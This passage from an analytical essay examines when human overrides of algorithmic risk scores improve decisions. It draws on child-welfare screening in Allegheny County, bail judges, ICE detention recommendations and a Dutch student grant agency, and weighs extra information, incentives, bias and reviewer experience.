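Useful overrides seem to require information that did not come from the model. Allegheny's screeners had information from the call and the original records. Employees at the Dutch student grant agency, by contrast, often added criteria such as distance from the parents' home, which the score already took into account. Participants in laboratory studies usually have only a few facts on a screen, most of which the software also used.

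The Colorado county designed its model to leave out the current allegation, partly to remind workers that their own diligence mattered. Grimon and Mills conclude that giving an algorithm more data is not always better when people make the final decision. A model that also analysed the call might predict better, but its reviewers would have less to add.

Extra information alone does not explain the difference, because judges also know things that a risk score leaves out. Incentives may explain part of it. The public may blame a judge if a defendant she releases commits a violent crime, while few people hear about a defendant who stayed in jail needlessly. A screener has a similar reason to be cautious, but her office can investigate only about 45% of reports, so sending an investigator to one family out of caution may make another family wait. ICE officers overrode recommendations to release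 people but almost never recommendations to detain them, and they do not seem to have faced a comparable limit.

Requiring approval for overrides can also help if staff's departures from the score are more biased than the score itself. This appears to have been true for high-risk families in Allegheny, and might have been for low-risk defendants in Kentucky. The requirement would do harm if the score were more biased. An agency can find out which is more biased only by comparing overrides across groups, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did for investigations. It should also compare individual reviewers, since an average over all bail judges would hide the 10% whose overrides helped.

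Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the explanation rests on comparisons between very different offices. Screeners' experience may matter as much as any of these conditions. Those who dealt with the faulty scores had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who start the job with the tool already in use will develop the same skill. The county has now used the tool for ten years and could begin to answer that by comparing the overrides of staff it hired before and after August 2016.
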